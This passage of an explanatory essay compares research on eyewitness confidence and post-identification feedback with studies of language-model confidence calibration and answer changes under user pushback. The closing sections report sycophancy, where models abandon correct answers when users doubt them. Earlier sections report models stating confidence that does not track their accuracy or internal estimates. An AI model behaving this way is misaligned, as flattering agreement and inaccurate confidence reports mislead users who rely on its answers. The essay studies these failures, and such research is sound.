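People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls as tasks get harder, but by less than accuracy does. A gap between average confidence and accuracy, such as 88% against 79%, therefore partly reflects how many hard questions the researchers chose.

Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their confidence on LifeEval had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual probability of being right, compared with 0.48 for the other six. Claude Haiku 3, one of those six, had an average confidence of 80% in guesses that had a 53% chance of being right, and its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The models in the two groups also differ in size, so reasoning may not fully explain the gap. To avoid this problem, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran the same model,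 GPT-5, at three levels of reasoning effort. Its results improved from the lowest level to the middle one but no further.

They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. The score reflects discrimination as well as calibration. In the earlier quiz example, Ben's ECE is far worse than Ana's, but his Brier score is better, at 0.17 against 0.21, because he was less sure of his wrong answers.

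ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions that the researchers kept private. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst score, 0.367, came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the comparison.

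Some strong models rarely express doubt. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it rated 118 answers at 90 or more, and about 22 were wrong. It rated only five answers lower, and four of those were wrong. A user who checked only the answers rated below 90 would have caught four of about 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely. It was close to calibrated in the audit's "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

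A model's confidence can also be far too high overall and still be higher for the problems it is more likely to resolve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The average estimate was 62%, but the model resolved only nine (10%). It resolved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%).

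The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, as with Ana, and 1 means perfect discrimination, as with Ben. The model's AUROC was 0.71, which is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. The ratings were also forecasts made before any attempt, whereas a witness rates a choice she has already made.

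How much trust a high confidence rating deserves depends on the model and the task. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in mathematical proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy at the highest confidence level was within one percentage point of its stated confidence. But weaker models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) answered 16–29% of questions correctly on a hard multiple-choice test and stated confidence 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy. A prompt's tone can also raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the model's internal probabilities, according to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026).

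### Confidence as readiness to commit

These studies treat stated confidence as an estimate, accurate or not, of the probability that an answer is right. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind argues that stated confidence is better understood as a sign of whether the model will stand by its answer. His experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had two phases.

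In the first phase, the model answered a question. It then received the question and its answer in a separate request and was asked to rate how likely the answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Nothing in this phase mentioned a later decision.

In the second phase, the model saw the question and its own answer again, but not its rating. It could commit to the answer, which would go to an imaginary user, or abstain, and the user would get "I don't know" instead. The instructions warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

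Kumaran compared the ratings with token probabilities. The first four models, Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3, answered multiple-choice questions with a single digit and no written reasoning, so the probability of that digit gave a direct measure of confidence. He adjusted these probabilities using a separate set of questions to reduce their calibration error. Each model answered two sets of questions, and in all eight combinations of model and question set, the model abstained more often when its answer was wrong.

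For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated what he calls the decision-truth gap:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention is the probability that an answer the model later committed to had a higher rating than one it later withheld. If the ratings have an AUROC of 0.73 for separating committed answers from withheld ones and 0.60 for separating right answers from wrong ones, the gap is +0.13.

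This was also the median gap for stated confidence on the labelled scale, where gaps ranged from +0.05 to +0.26. The adjusted token probabilities had a median gap of +0.018 and also separated right answers from wrong ones better. Their AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the labelled ratings.

The gap for stated confidence remained when Kumaran removed the warning from the instructions and when he asked for a number from 0 to 100. It also appeared in four reasoning models, with a median of +0.16 across four sets of questions. Token probabilities are a weaker comparison for these models, because a model that has finished reasoning often gives its next token a probability close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

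### Could a threshold explain the gap?

As Kumaran points out, the gap alone does not prove that stated confidence reflects anything other than an estimate of correctness. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever her own forecast puts the chance of rain above 50%. Her forecast estimates only the chance of rain, yet it perfectly predicts whether she takes an umbrella and imperfectly predicts whether it rains. Similarly, if a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below some threshold, its confidence would predict abstention better than correctness, even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness.

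To address this objection, Kumaran ran a residual analysis. For each combination of model and question set, he fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If two answers have the same token probability but the model rates one "Highly likely" and the other much lower, the first has a higher residual. He then tested whether the residuals predicted correctness or abstention, and repeated the analysis with stated confidence and token probability swapped.

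| Part not shared with the other measure | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The paper's supplement gives 0.67 rather than 0.64 for stated confidence, but the pattern is the same. Part of stated confidence predicts the model's decision without predicting whether the answer is right. If that part reflected evidence about the answer that the token probabilities had missed, it should also have predicted correctness. This explanation is therefore unlikely for the models tested.

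However, the threshold objection still applies in another form. Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness, the residual would be only noise and would predict neither outcome. But in his description of this case, the model abstains when its stated confidence, including the noise, falls below the threshold, so the noise would also affect whether it abstains.

Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model estimates 45% for one and 75% for the other, perhaps because one of the names is more familiar. If it withholds every answer it puts below 50%, it will withhold the first and give the second. The errors in its estimates predict whether it abstains but not whether the answer is correct, just as the residuals do in Kumaran's results.

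The results count against random error in the rating alone, because the decision came from a separate request that did not show the rating. Whatever produced the residual must have affected both. It could be a readiness to commit that is unrelated to accuracy, or a mistaken estimate of accuracy that the model uses for both the rating and the decision. The behavioural results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, users face the same practical problem, which is that part of the stated confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right. A developer trying to fix it would need to know which explanation is correct.

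### Evidence from inside the model

Kumaran also examined the two Gemma models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes each token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers.

He recorded Gemma 4's activations just after its answer, before the request to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared after the model answered.

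The contrast between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it looks. The model's activations produce its decision, so they could predict that decision well even if it rested entirely on an estimate of accuracy. They could still be worse at predicting whether the answer is right, because that depends on facts that the model may have learned wrongly or not at all.

Steering is a more direct test because the researcher changes the activations and observes the effect. Kumaran averaged Gemma 4's activations over 100 answers with high stated confidence and subtracted the average over 100 answers with low stated confidence. The difference is a direction, meaning a pattern of change in the activations, that goes with higher stated confidence. He removed the part it shared with a similar direction for token probability and added the rest to the activations while the model made its decision on 200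 other questions.

Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The direction specific to stated confidence can therefore affect the decision to abstain as well as predict it. Kumaran claims only that the rating and the decision depend on the same internal state, not that the rating causes the decision.

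The steering test still does not show what that state represents. Even if the direction encoded a mistaken estimate of accuracy, lowering that estimate would make the model abstain more. The test also covers only one model, because in Gemma 3 the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) explain poor calibration differently. They argue that a model's activations contain a good estimate of its accuracy, but that the model does not use this estimate when it states its confidence.

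Researchers studied three small open models. They asked each question 50 times, recorded how often the model was right, and trained a probe to predict that frequency from the model's activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when they asked it to rate its chances of being right without solving the problem.

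The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). Kumaran found a similar separation between correctness and the decision to commit, but he measured it after the model had answered.

Miao and Ungar then corrected the models' stated confidence by steering it, on each maths problem, towards a target set by the accuracy probe. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 15 points to 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35 to 3 in Mistral 7B and from 36 to 11 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The models' activations therefore contained information about accuracy that was missing from their ordinary ratings.

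That information may be less useful outside the test. A probe must be trained on questions with known answers, and it may learn something that only happens to accompany accuracy on those questions. Tran trained a probe on first answers and reapplied it after a user simply repeated the question. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe's output rose even for answers that stayed wrong, but this result did not hold in four of the other models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that methods based on activations reach a ceiling in reasoning models and that better discrimination tends to come with worse calibration.

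Miao and Ungar also report that when they asked for a confidence rating and a solution together, the directions for confidence and accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but their prompt asks for the rating first, so the written solution cannot have influenced the rating.

Their results also limit what we can conclude from Kumaran's comparison with token probabilities. On their maths problems, token probabilities had an ECE of 68 to 75 points, far worse than stated confidence. They used unadjusted probabilities from models that solved the problems step by step, whereas Kumaran adjusted the probabilities of one-digit answers from his four non-reasoning models. Token probability is therefore not generally a more reliable measure of accuracy than stated confidence.

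### Comparing the first reports of witnesses and models

The most confident witnesses in Brewer and Wells's experiment were right about as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tasks are too different for the similarity to mean much. The difference at low confidence matters more. The least confident witnesses were usually wrong, so their hesitation was a useful warning, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost no such warnings.

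In signal detection theory, a witness's choice and her confidence both depend on how well a face matches her memory. Her confidence might therefore predict whether she will stand by her choice as well as whether it is correct, so it is too simple to say that witnesses report accuracy and models report commitment. Kumaran notes that studies of human confidence do not usually test whether it predicts a later decision better than it predicts accuracy.

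A witness's first report is good evidence because researchers have measured how often witnesses are right at each level of confidence, under known conditions. To treat a model's first report as good evidence, researchers need a similar record for the same model, kind of question and wording of the request. Even with that record, if a model states lower confidence after a user objects, researchers who record only stated confidence cannot tell whether its estimate of its own accuracy has fallen or it has become less ready to stand by the answer.

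## How feedback inflates a witness's confidence

Jennifer Thompson became more certain after detectives praised her choice, but she might have become more certain without the praise. To measure the effect of praise, psychologists praise some witnesses, chosen at random, and not others, then compare how certain the two groups remember being when they made their choice. They call the difference the post-identification feedback effect.

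### The 1998 experiment

Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield published the first experiments on this effect in 1998. Participants watched surveillance footage of a man passing the camera and then tried to identify him from a set of photographs. He was not in any of them, so everyone who picked a face was wrong.

The experimenter then told one group, "Good, you identified the suspect." The experimenter told a second group that the suspect was someone else in the lineup and gave that person's number. A third group heard nothing about their choice. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should have remembered the man about equally well.

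All the participants then answered eleven questions. One asked how certain they had been when they made the identification. Others asked how good a view they had, how much attention they paid to the man's face, how easy the choice was and how willing they would be to testify. A few had factual answers, such as how many seconds his face was in view. Yui Fukushima reused the questions with the same video in *Does post-identification feedback affect eyewitness' behaviour?* (Fukushima, 2024).

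Praise raised witnesses' remembered certainty by 1.56 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.8 is by convention a large effect. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, the average witness who heard praise remembered being more certain than 94% of those who got no feedback. Praise inflated ten of the eleven answers, while telling witnesses they were wrong changed only four, and by much less.

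The questions were about the past because feedback shouldn't change a witness's answers about it. If someone who seems to know tells her she was right, she has grounds to be more certain from then on. But she has no grounds for remembering more certainty than she felt before the feedback, or a better view of the man than she had.

In a real investigation, "Good" means only that the witness chose the person the police suspect, so witnesses also hear it when that suspect is innocent.

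### The size and reach of the effect

Other laboratories soon repeated the experiment. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, combined the results of 20 tests involving more than 2,400 witnesses. Confirming feedback had large effects on most answers, including those about how certain witnesses remembered being, how good their view was and how much attention they paid. The effects were smaller for factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view, and for disconfirming feedback.

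In 2014 Steblay, Wells and Douglass published a larger analysis of 20 articles with about 7,000 participants. The National Academies' *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*, a set of slides, gives these effects of confirming feedback:

| What the witness reported | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| Certainty at the time of the identification | 0.98 |
| Willingness to testify | 0.98 |
| Having a good basis for the identification | 0.90 |
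| Ease of the identification | 0.86 |
| Quality of the view | 0.58 |
| Attention paid | 0.48 |

The effect on certainty is smaller than in the first experiment but still large. The effects on reported view and attention also matter, because courts treat both as signs that a witness is reliable. A jury may think that a witness's reports of a good view and close attention independently support the witness's confidence, when the same remark inflated all three.

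Praise also makes mistaken witnesses more likely to report high confidence, the level at which witnesses are most persuasive, and the average does not show this. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports that, in the 2014 analysis, 6% of mistaken witnesses who heard no feedback claimed at least 80% confidence, compared with 29% of those who heard praise.

Most experiments used lineups without the culprit and did not warn witnesses that he might be missing. This gives researchers many mistaken identifications to study, but some of those witnesses would probably have chosen nobody after a proper warning, so they may be less certain than real witnesses and easier to influence. But in 2004 Semmler, Brewer and Wells found the effect in witnesses who had been warned, whether or not the culprit was in the lineup, and even in those who had rejected the lineup. Smalarz also cites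 a 2007 study by Wright and Skagerberg that found it in people who had witnessed serious crimes.

The effect also does not depend on rating scales. Researchers usually ask witnesses for a number, but police often write down the witness's own words. *In your own words, how certain are you?* (Kenchel, Greenspan and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback distorted confidence whether witnesses expressed it in words, numbers or both.

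One exception is *Does the Post-Identification Feedback Effect Persist in Eyewitnesses Viewing Multiple Perpetrator Line-ups?* (Methola, 2023), a master's thesis in which feedback did not significantly change the confidence of about 200 witnesses. The presence of several culprits probably does not explain this result. *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* (Bell, Menne and Buchner, 2026) also used a staged crime with several culprits, and feedback did change the confidence of its 1,565 participants. That experiment was better able to detect an effect because it was much larger and each participant viewed four lineups and received both positive and negative feedback.

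It is less clear whether praise changes what witnesses do. Witnesses who hear it say they are more willing to testify, but saying so doesn't commit them to anything. Fukushima ran four online experiments with a total of more than 1,400 participants and asked them to take small steps towards giving evidence, such as recording a statement or letting lawyers use their identification. Praise inflated their memories in all four experiments but did not consistently make them more likely to agree to these steps.

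There were hints that feedback affected witnesses' behaviour. In the second experiment, witnesses who heard praise agreed more often to let lawyers have their data. In the fourth, witnesses who read that 93% of participants had chosen the same person wrote longer statements. A larger effect could have gone unnoticed in the second and third experiments, because between 85% and 96% of participants agreed to the requests whatever feedback they received.

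### Feedback two days later

In all the early experiments, witnesses received feedback within three minutes of choosing and answered the questions within another three. A real witness might not receive feedback from an officer or prosecutor until days later. Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, tested whether the delay matters.

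In one experiment, 253 students watched a one-minute video of a man on a roof dropping an object down an air shaft, and were then told that he had planted a bomb. Each student viewed six photographs, none of them of the bomber. The experimenter encouraged reluctant students to pick the person as best they could. The students received confirming, disconfirming or no feedback, either immediately or 48 hours later, and answered the questions either immediately or 48 hours later. The table shows the average certainty they remembered having.

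| Feedback | No delay | Immediate feedback, questions after 48 hours | Feedback and questions after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 64% | 76% | 71% |
| Disconfirming | 49% | 45% | 37% |
| None | 37% | 44% | 44% |

The two 44% figures come from the same group, since a student who never receives feedback can't receive it early or late.

Confirming feedback had a large effect on remembered certainty (d = 1.19), and neither delay significantly changed it. Of the students who heard praise, 23% remembered being at least 90% certain, compared with 2% of those who heard nothing. So even if an officer says nothing at the lineup, a confirming remark two days later can inflate the certainty a witness remembers.

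The experiment is weaker evidence that delay makes no difference at all. It had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized change in the effect, and in real cases months can pass between identification and trial.

Disconfirming feedback did not lower remembered certainty. The three groups that received it averaged 44%, slightly more than the two groups that received no feedback. Ratings of about 40% have room to fall, so the bottom of the scale is probably not the reason. Wells and colleagues suggest that people revise their memories more readily when the news is welcome. They cite a study of the launch of the euro. When the currency rose, people who had wanted it to rise tended to believe they had expected it, while those who had preferred a fall did not.

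### Why mistaken witnesses gain more

Bradfield, Wells and Olson tested both accurate and mistaken witnesses in 2002. The correlation between certainty and accuracy was 0.58 without feedback and 0.37 after confirming feedback. An equal rise in certainty for all witnesses would have left the correlation unchanged, but the feedback raised the certainty of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, bringing the two groups' ratings closer together.

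The size of the gap depends on how many witnesses were right. If half of them were, the correlations can be converted with this formula, where d is the difference between the average ratings of accurate and mistaken witnesses, in standard deviations:

r = d / √(d² + 4)

Without praise, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.58. With praise, it was 0.37. If there are as many accurate witnesses as mistaken ones, these correlations correspond to gaps in confidence between the two groups of 1.4 and 0.8 standard deviations. Praise therefore removed almost half of the difference in confidence that a jury could have used to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

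Feedback may raise accurate witnesses' confidence less because they have better evidence of their own. The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in 1972 that people infer their attitudes from outside clues when their internal clues are weak. If the culprit's face strongly matches a witness's memory, she can judge her certainty from that match. A witness who chose the closest match among six strangers has little such evidence, so an officer's remark can influence her more. Accurate witnesses also tend to start higher on the confidence scale, which leaves them less room to rise.

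### How witnesses work out their past certainty

In 1999 Wells and Bradfield proposed that witnesses have little memory of how certain they were when they chose. A witness choosing a face is thinking about the face, not rating her own confidence, so when someone later asks how certain she was, she has to infer an answer. If she believes she chose the right man, she may reason that she must have been fairly sure and had a good view.

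In one experiment, witnesses spent three minutes before any feedback thinking privately about how certain they were, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. This largely eliminated the feedback effect. The exercise did not help witnesses who did it after feedback, which is what one would expect if it works by giving them an earlier judgment to remember.

Semmler, Brewer and Wells asked some witnesses how confident they had been when they made the identification and others how confident they were now. Among witnesses who had been praised, average confidence was 74.4 for the first question and 72.5 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 100. The witnesses seem to have used their present confidence as a guide to their past confidence, though some may have missed the difference in wording.

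Witnesses also can't tell whether confirming feedback has influenced them. In the 2003 experiment, 65% of the students who received it denied that it had affected their answer about certainty. Among students who denied being influenced, those who received confirming feedback averaged 67% certainty, while those told they were wrong averaged 41%. The gap was about as wide among students who admitted being influenced. If a lawyer asks a witness whether the detective's comments affected her, a sincere "no" is therefore weak evidence that they didn't.

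The results on delay are harder to fit into this account. Wells and colleagues had expected two days without feedback to have the same effect as the three minutes of private thought, because witnesses would have time to form their own opinions. When the delay did not have that effect, they concluded that witnesses form almost no impression of their certainty until somebody asks. Their explanation fits the result, but they did not record what the students thought about during those two days.

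Charman, Carlucci, Vallano and Gregory proposed a fuller explanation in 2010, the selective cue integration framework. They agree that witnesses construct their confidence when asked and rely on outside clues when their memory is weak. But they argue that a witness looks for information that supports her choice and is critical of information that contradicts it. She then checks whether the supporting information comes from a credible source, and includes it in her judgment unless something makes her doubt it.

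This explains why praise has more effect than bad news. Simple inference does not explain it, because a witness who infers her past certainty from whether she was right should infer low certainty when she hears she was wrong. But witnesses do not always dismiss bad news. Disconfirming feedback reduced confidence in *When Snitches Corroborate*, by Erickson, Lampinen and colleagues, and in the first experiments on feedback from another witness.

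The framework also predicts that feedback from a discredited source will have no effect. Quinlivan and colleagues confirmed this in 2010 by leading witnesses to suspect that the person who had praised them was inaccurate or untruthful. These witnesses did not show the usual inflation.

Erickson and colleagues tested feedback from a source that ought to arouse suspicion, the jailhouse informant. This is a prisoner who tells police that a suspect has confessed to him, and who may gain from saying so. Nearly 200 students each saw a woman steal a laptop from the laboratory and then picked someone from a lineup that did not include her. Two days later, the experimenter phoned them with news of the investigation. Confirmation from an informant affected the students' confidence as much as a confession by the suspect herself.

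The two results are compatible if a dubious source protects only witnesses who notice the problem. Quinlivan's team made their witnesses suspicious, whereas the students had to recognise the informant's motive for themselves. In a 2008 study by Neuschatz and colleagues, mock jurors thought an informant was testifying because he wanted to help, even when they read that he would get five years off his sentence.

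The protection from private thought can also wear off. Quinlivan and colleagues reported in 2009 that it had disappeared when witnesses gave their confidence a week later. The witnesses may have forgotten their earlier judgment sooner than the praise.

### Whether memory of the culprit changes

Laura Smalarz and Gary Wells asked in 2014 whether praise affects a witness's memory of the culprit as well as her reported certainty. They had 145 witnesses make mistaken identifications from lineups without the culprit and praised some of them. The experimenter then pretended to have shown them the wrong lineup, told them to disregard it and showed them another that included the culprit. Witnesses who had heard praise were worse at identifying him.

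The researchers concluded that praise impairs memory of the culprit's face. Some witnesses may instead have still believed the praise, thought they had already identified the right man, and been reluctant to choose anyone else. Either way, investigators can't rely on a second lineup to correct a mistaken identification that an officer has praised.

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Disconfirming feedback impairs subsequent eyewitness identification of a different culprit*, Palmer, Brewer and colleagues (2023) cite research on crimes with one suspect, where confirming feedback improved later identifications and disconfirming feedback worsened them. The results may differ because Smalarz and Wells praised only mistaken choices, which could have led witnesses to associate the crime with the wrong face.

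Feedback can also affect later choices without changing memory of a face. In two experiments with 557 witnesses, Palmer, Brewer and colleagues (*Eyewitness identifications of multiple culprits*, 2020) gave some witnesses disconfirming feedback after a lineup for one culprit, which could make them worse at identifying a second culprit from a different lineup. The feedback contained no information about the second culprit's face, so it more likely changed how much witnesses trusted their memories or how they approached the next lineup.

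Bell and colleagues used a statistical model to separate confidence from the processes that lead to a choice. A witness may recognise the culprit, realise the culprit is absent, pick a suspect who stands out unfairly, or guess. The model estimates how often each of these happens and how confident witnesses are afterwards. Positive and negative feedback changed confidence but not the estimates for the four processes. This supports the model, since a remark made after a choice can't alter how the witness made it. The finding does not show whether the remark changes what the witness remembers at the next lineup.

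### What observers can still tell

Feedback would do less damage if jurors could set aside a witness's inflated confidence and rely on other signs of accuracy. Smalarz and Wells tested this in *Post-Identification Feedback to Eyewitnesses Impairs Evaluators' Abilities to Discriminate* (2014). Witnesses to a simulated crime made accurate or mistaken identifications. The researchers praised some of them, then filmed all the witnesses answering questions about what they had seen. The interviewer did not know who had been right or who had been praised. New participants watched the videos and judged whether each witness was accurate.

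| | Accurate witnesses believed | Mistaken witnesses believed |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 70% | 36% |
| Confirming feedback | about 63% | about 63% |

When witnesses received no feedback, observers could distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, though imperfectly. If half of the witnesses were accurate, 66% of those the observers believed would be accurate. If the witnesses had been praised, that figure would be 50%, no better than choosing witnesses at random.

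Almost all of the change came from mistaken witnesses, whom observers believed far more often after praise. Praise did not make accurate witnesses more believable. An officer who praises witnesses to give them courage for the trial therefore risks making only the mistaken ones more persuasive.

### Recording confidence before feedback

A witness who only thinks to herself about how sure she is must later rely on memory to report how sure she was. If an officer writes down her confidence before anyone comments on her choice, the record stays the same even if her memory changes.

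*Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2020) shows why a witness's initial confidence needs to be recorded even when the lineup is conducted well. Witnesses viewed a lineup under pristine conditions and stated their confidence. A week later, some received feedback, either a comment on their accuracy or a suggestive question that misstated their original confidence. Those who heard a confirming comment later remembered being more confident than they had originally reported.

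In *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability*, participants who received no feedback also remembered being more confident than they had been, so preventing feedback is not enough to make a witness's memory of her confidence reliable. But in the 2003 experiment, students who received no feedback gave much the same answers after 48 hours as they had on the first day. The longer delay in *Eyewitness Confidence Malleability* may explain the difference.

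Greenspan and Loftus could detect these changes because they had the original statements. Smalarz tested two ways that recording a witness's early answers might help a jury. Answering questions about certainty, view and attention before feedback might protect the witness's later testimony, as private thought had in a 1999 study. Showing observers a video of those answers might also help them correct for any remaining inflation.

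Neither benefit appeared. However, feedback did not impair observers' ability to distinguish accurate from mistaken witnesses in this experiment, although it had in 2014. The video therefore had no impairment to correct, so its failure here provides little evidence of what it might do when feedback has misled observers. The experiment also leaves some doubt about how regularly feedback misleads them.

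Studies of mock jurors have had mixed results. Bradfield and McQuiston found in 2004 that jurors who learned a witness's confidence had risen were more favourable to the defence. In 2008, Jones, Williams and Brewer studied what they called a confidence epiphany, in which the witness explains the rise by saying that she has thought more about the crime and become surer. Jurors who accepted this explanation judged her more favourably than those who thought the rise had some other cause. A witness who doesn't know that praise influenced her could give this explanation honestly.

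Douglass and Jones found in 2013 that a video of a witness's original statement influenced jurors more than a transcript did, because they could see how she behaved as she gave it. A witness who says "I think so" hesitantly may seem more confident in a transcript than she did in person.

A video can also mislead jurors if it includes the officer's response. According to *An Examination of the Effects of Post-Identification Feedback on Jurors* (2019), feedback appears to act as confirmation for jurors as well as witnesses. An officer who says "Good, you got him" on camera could persuade both the witness and the jury. An officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect can't give that confirmation, but the witness may still learn later that the police have charged the man she chose.

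## How user pushback changes a model's answer and confidence

When an officer praises a witness, her confidence rises but her choice stays the same. A language model answers again after every message, so pushback, meaning a user message that doubts or contradicts the model's answer, can change its answer as well as its confidence. A model that is 80% sure before and after pushback may be 80% sure of two different answers. Studies of pushback therefore have to track both the answer and the confidence.

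A user who objects to a model's answer can express doubt, suggest another answer or give evidence. Suppose a model has said that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Asking "Are you sure?" expresses only doubt. Saying "I think it's Sydney" suggests another answer, which deserves more weight the more the user knows about Australia. Quoting an encyclopaedia gives evidence. Many experiments combine these kinds of objection, which makes it hard to tell what changed the model's answer.

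### The first experiments

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five AI assistants showed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, on four kinds of writing task. The paper traced this partly to training, in which developers use people's judgments of which responses are better. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one.

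In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a user objects without offering another answer. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, a simulated user challenges the choice, and the model confirms or changes it. Across 67,640 conversations with ten models, the models changed 46% of their answers on average and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

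The effect of a challenge depended heavily on its wording. "Are you sure?" changed 27% of answers and lowered accuracy by 8 points. "I don't think so, are you sure?" added only that the user disagreed, but it changed 57% of answers and lowered accuracy by 23 points. A challenge from a user who claimed a PhD in linguistics changed fewer answers (47%).

Every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its answers were right to begin with, so changing right answers lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, while changing wrong ones could raise it by at most 3.5.

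### When a challenge improves accuracy

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a general rule for this trade-off. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons after a challenge, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is:

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

A challenge therefore improves accuracy only if *a* is below c / (c + k). The more questions a model answers correctly at first, the more correct answers it could change to wrong ones when it reconsiders.

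Lee challenged four small open models on their answers to multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. Qwen3 4B first answered 66% of the questions correctly. When its reply to the challenge was limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy hardly changed. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14% and corrected 43%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. At those rates, a challenge raises accuracy if fewer than 76% of the model's first answers are right.

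This may partly explain the large losses in the FlipFlop experiment, where the models typically replied to the challenge in only 36 words. But even with room to reason, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, so initial doubt can't explain all of its reversals.

A concession is also a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. OLMo 2 7B began 80% of its long replies with a phrase such as "You're right", yet it changed only 20% of its right answers.

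Making a model less likely to change its answers is not a good solution. Lee steered Qwen3 4B's activations to make it keep its answer, in a test where it answered without reasoning. The model stopped abandoning right answers, but it also corrected under 2% of its wrong ones, down from 14%, and its accuracy did not improve.

### Doubt and competing answers

Tran kept a model's first answers fixed and varied only the user's next message, to separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of suggesting a different answer. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly (59.5%).

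| The user's next message | Wrong answers corrected, out of 81 | Right answers lost, out of 119 | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
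| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Most of the losses in the second-to-last row are scoring errors. Tran concludes that the model responds to the answer the user states, not to the user's stance. This is true of corrections. Across the models and datasets in the main comparison, supplying the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because a bare challenge, which contains no answer, still made the model abandon 60% of its right answers. The challenge also didn't help the model find better answers.

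The model was also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. When the user only stated an answer, the model gave up 65% of its right answers if the suggestion was wrong and corrected 70% of its errors if the suggestion was right. When the user also said that the model's answer was wrong, it gave up only 25% of its right answers and corrected 80% of its errors. Tran does not explain why explicit disagreement made wrong suggestions less persuasive.

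Pushback from real users would probably do less harm than these figures suggest, because experimenters challenge every answer, while users are more likely to challenge wrong ones. At the rates in the table, bare challenges would correct as many answers as they spoil if users challenged wrong answers about six times as often as right ones. Tran also asked for brief answers, and Lee's results suggest that a model given room to reason would correct more of its errors.

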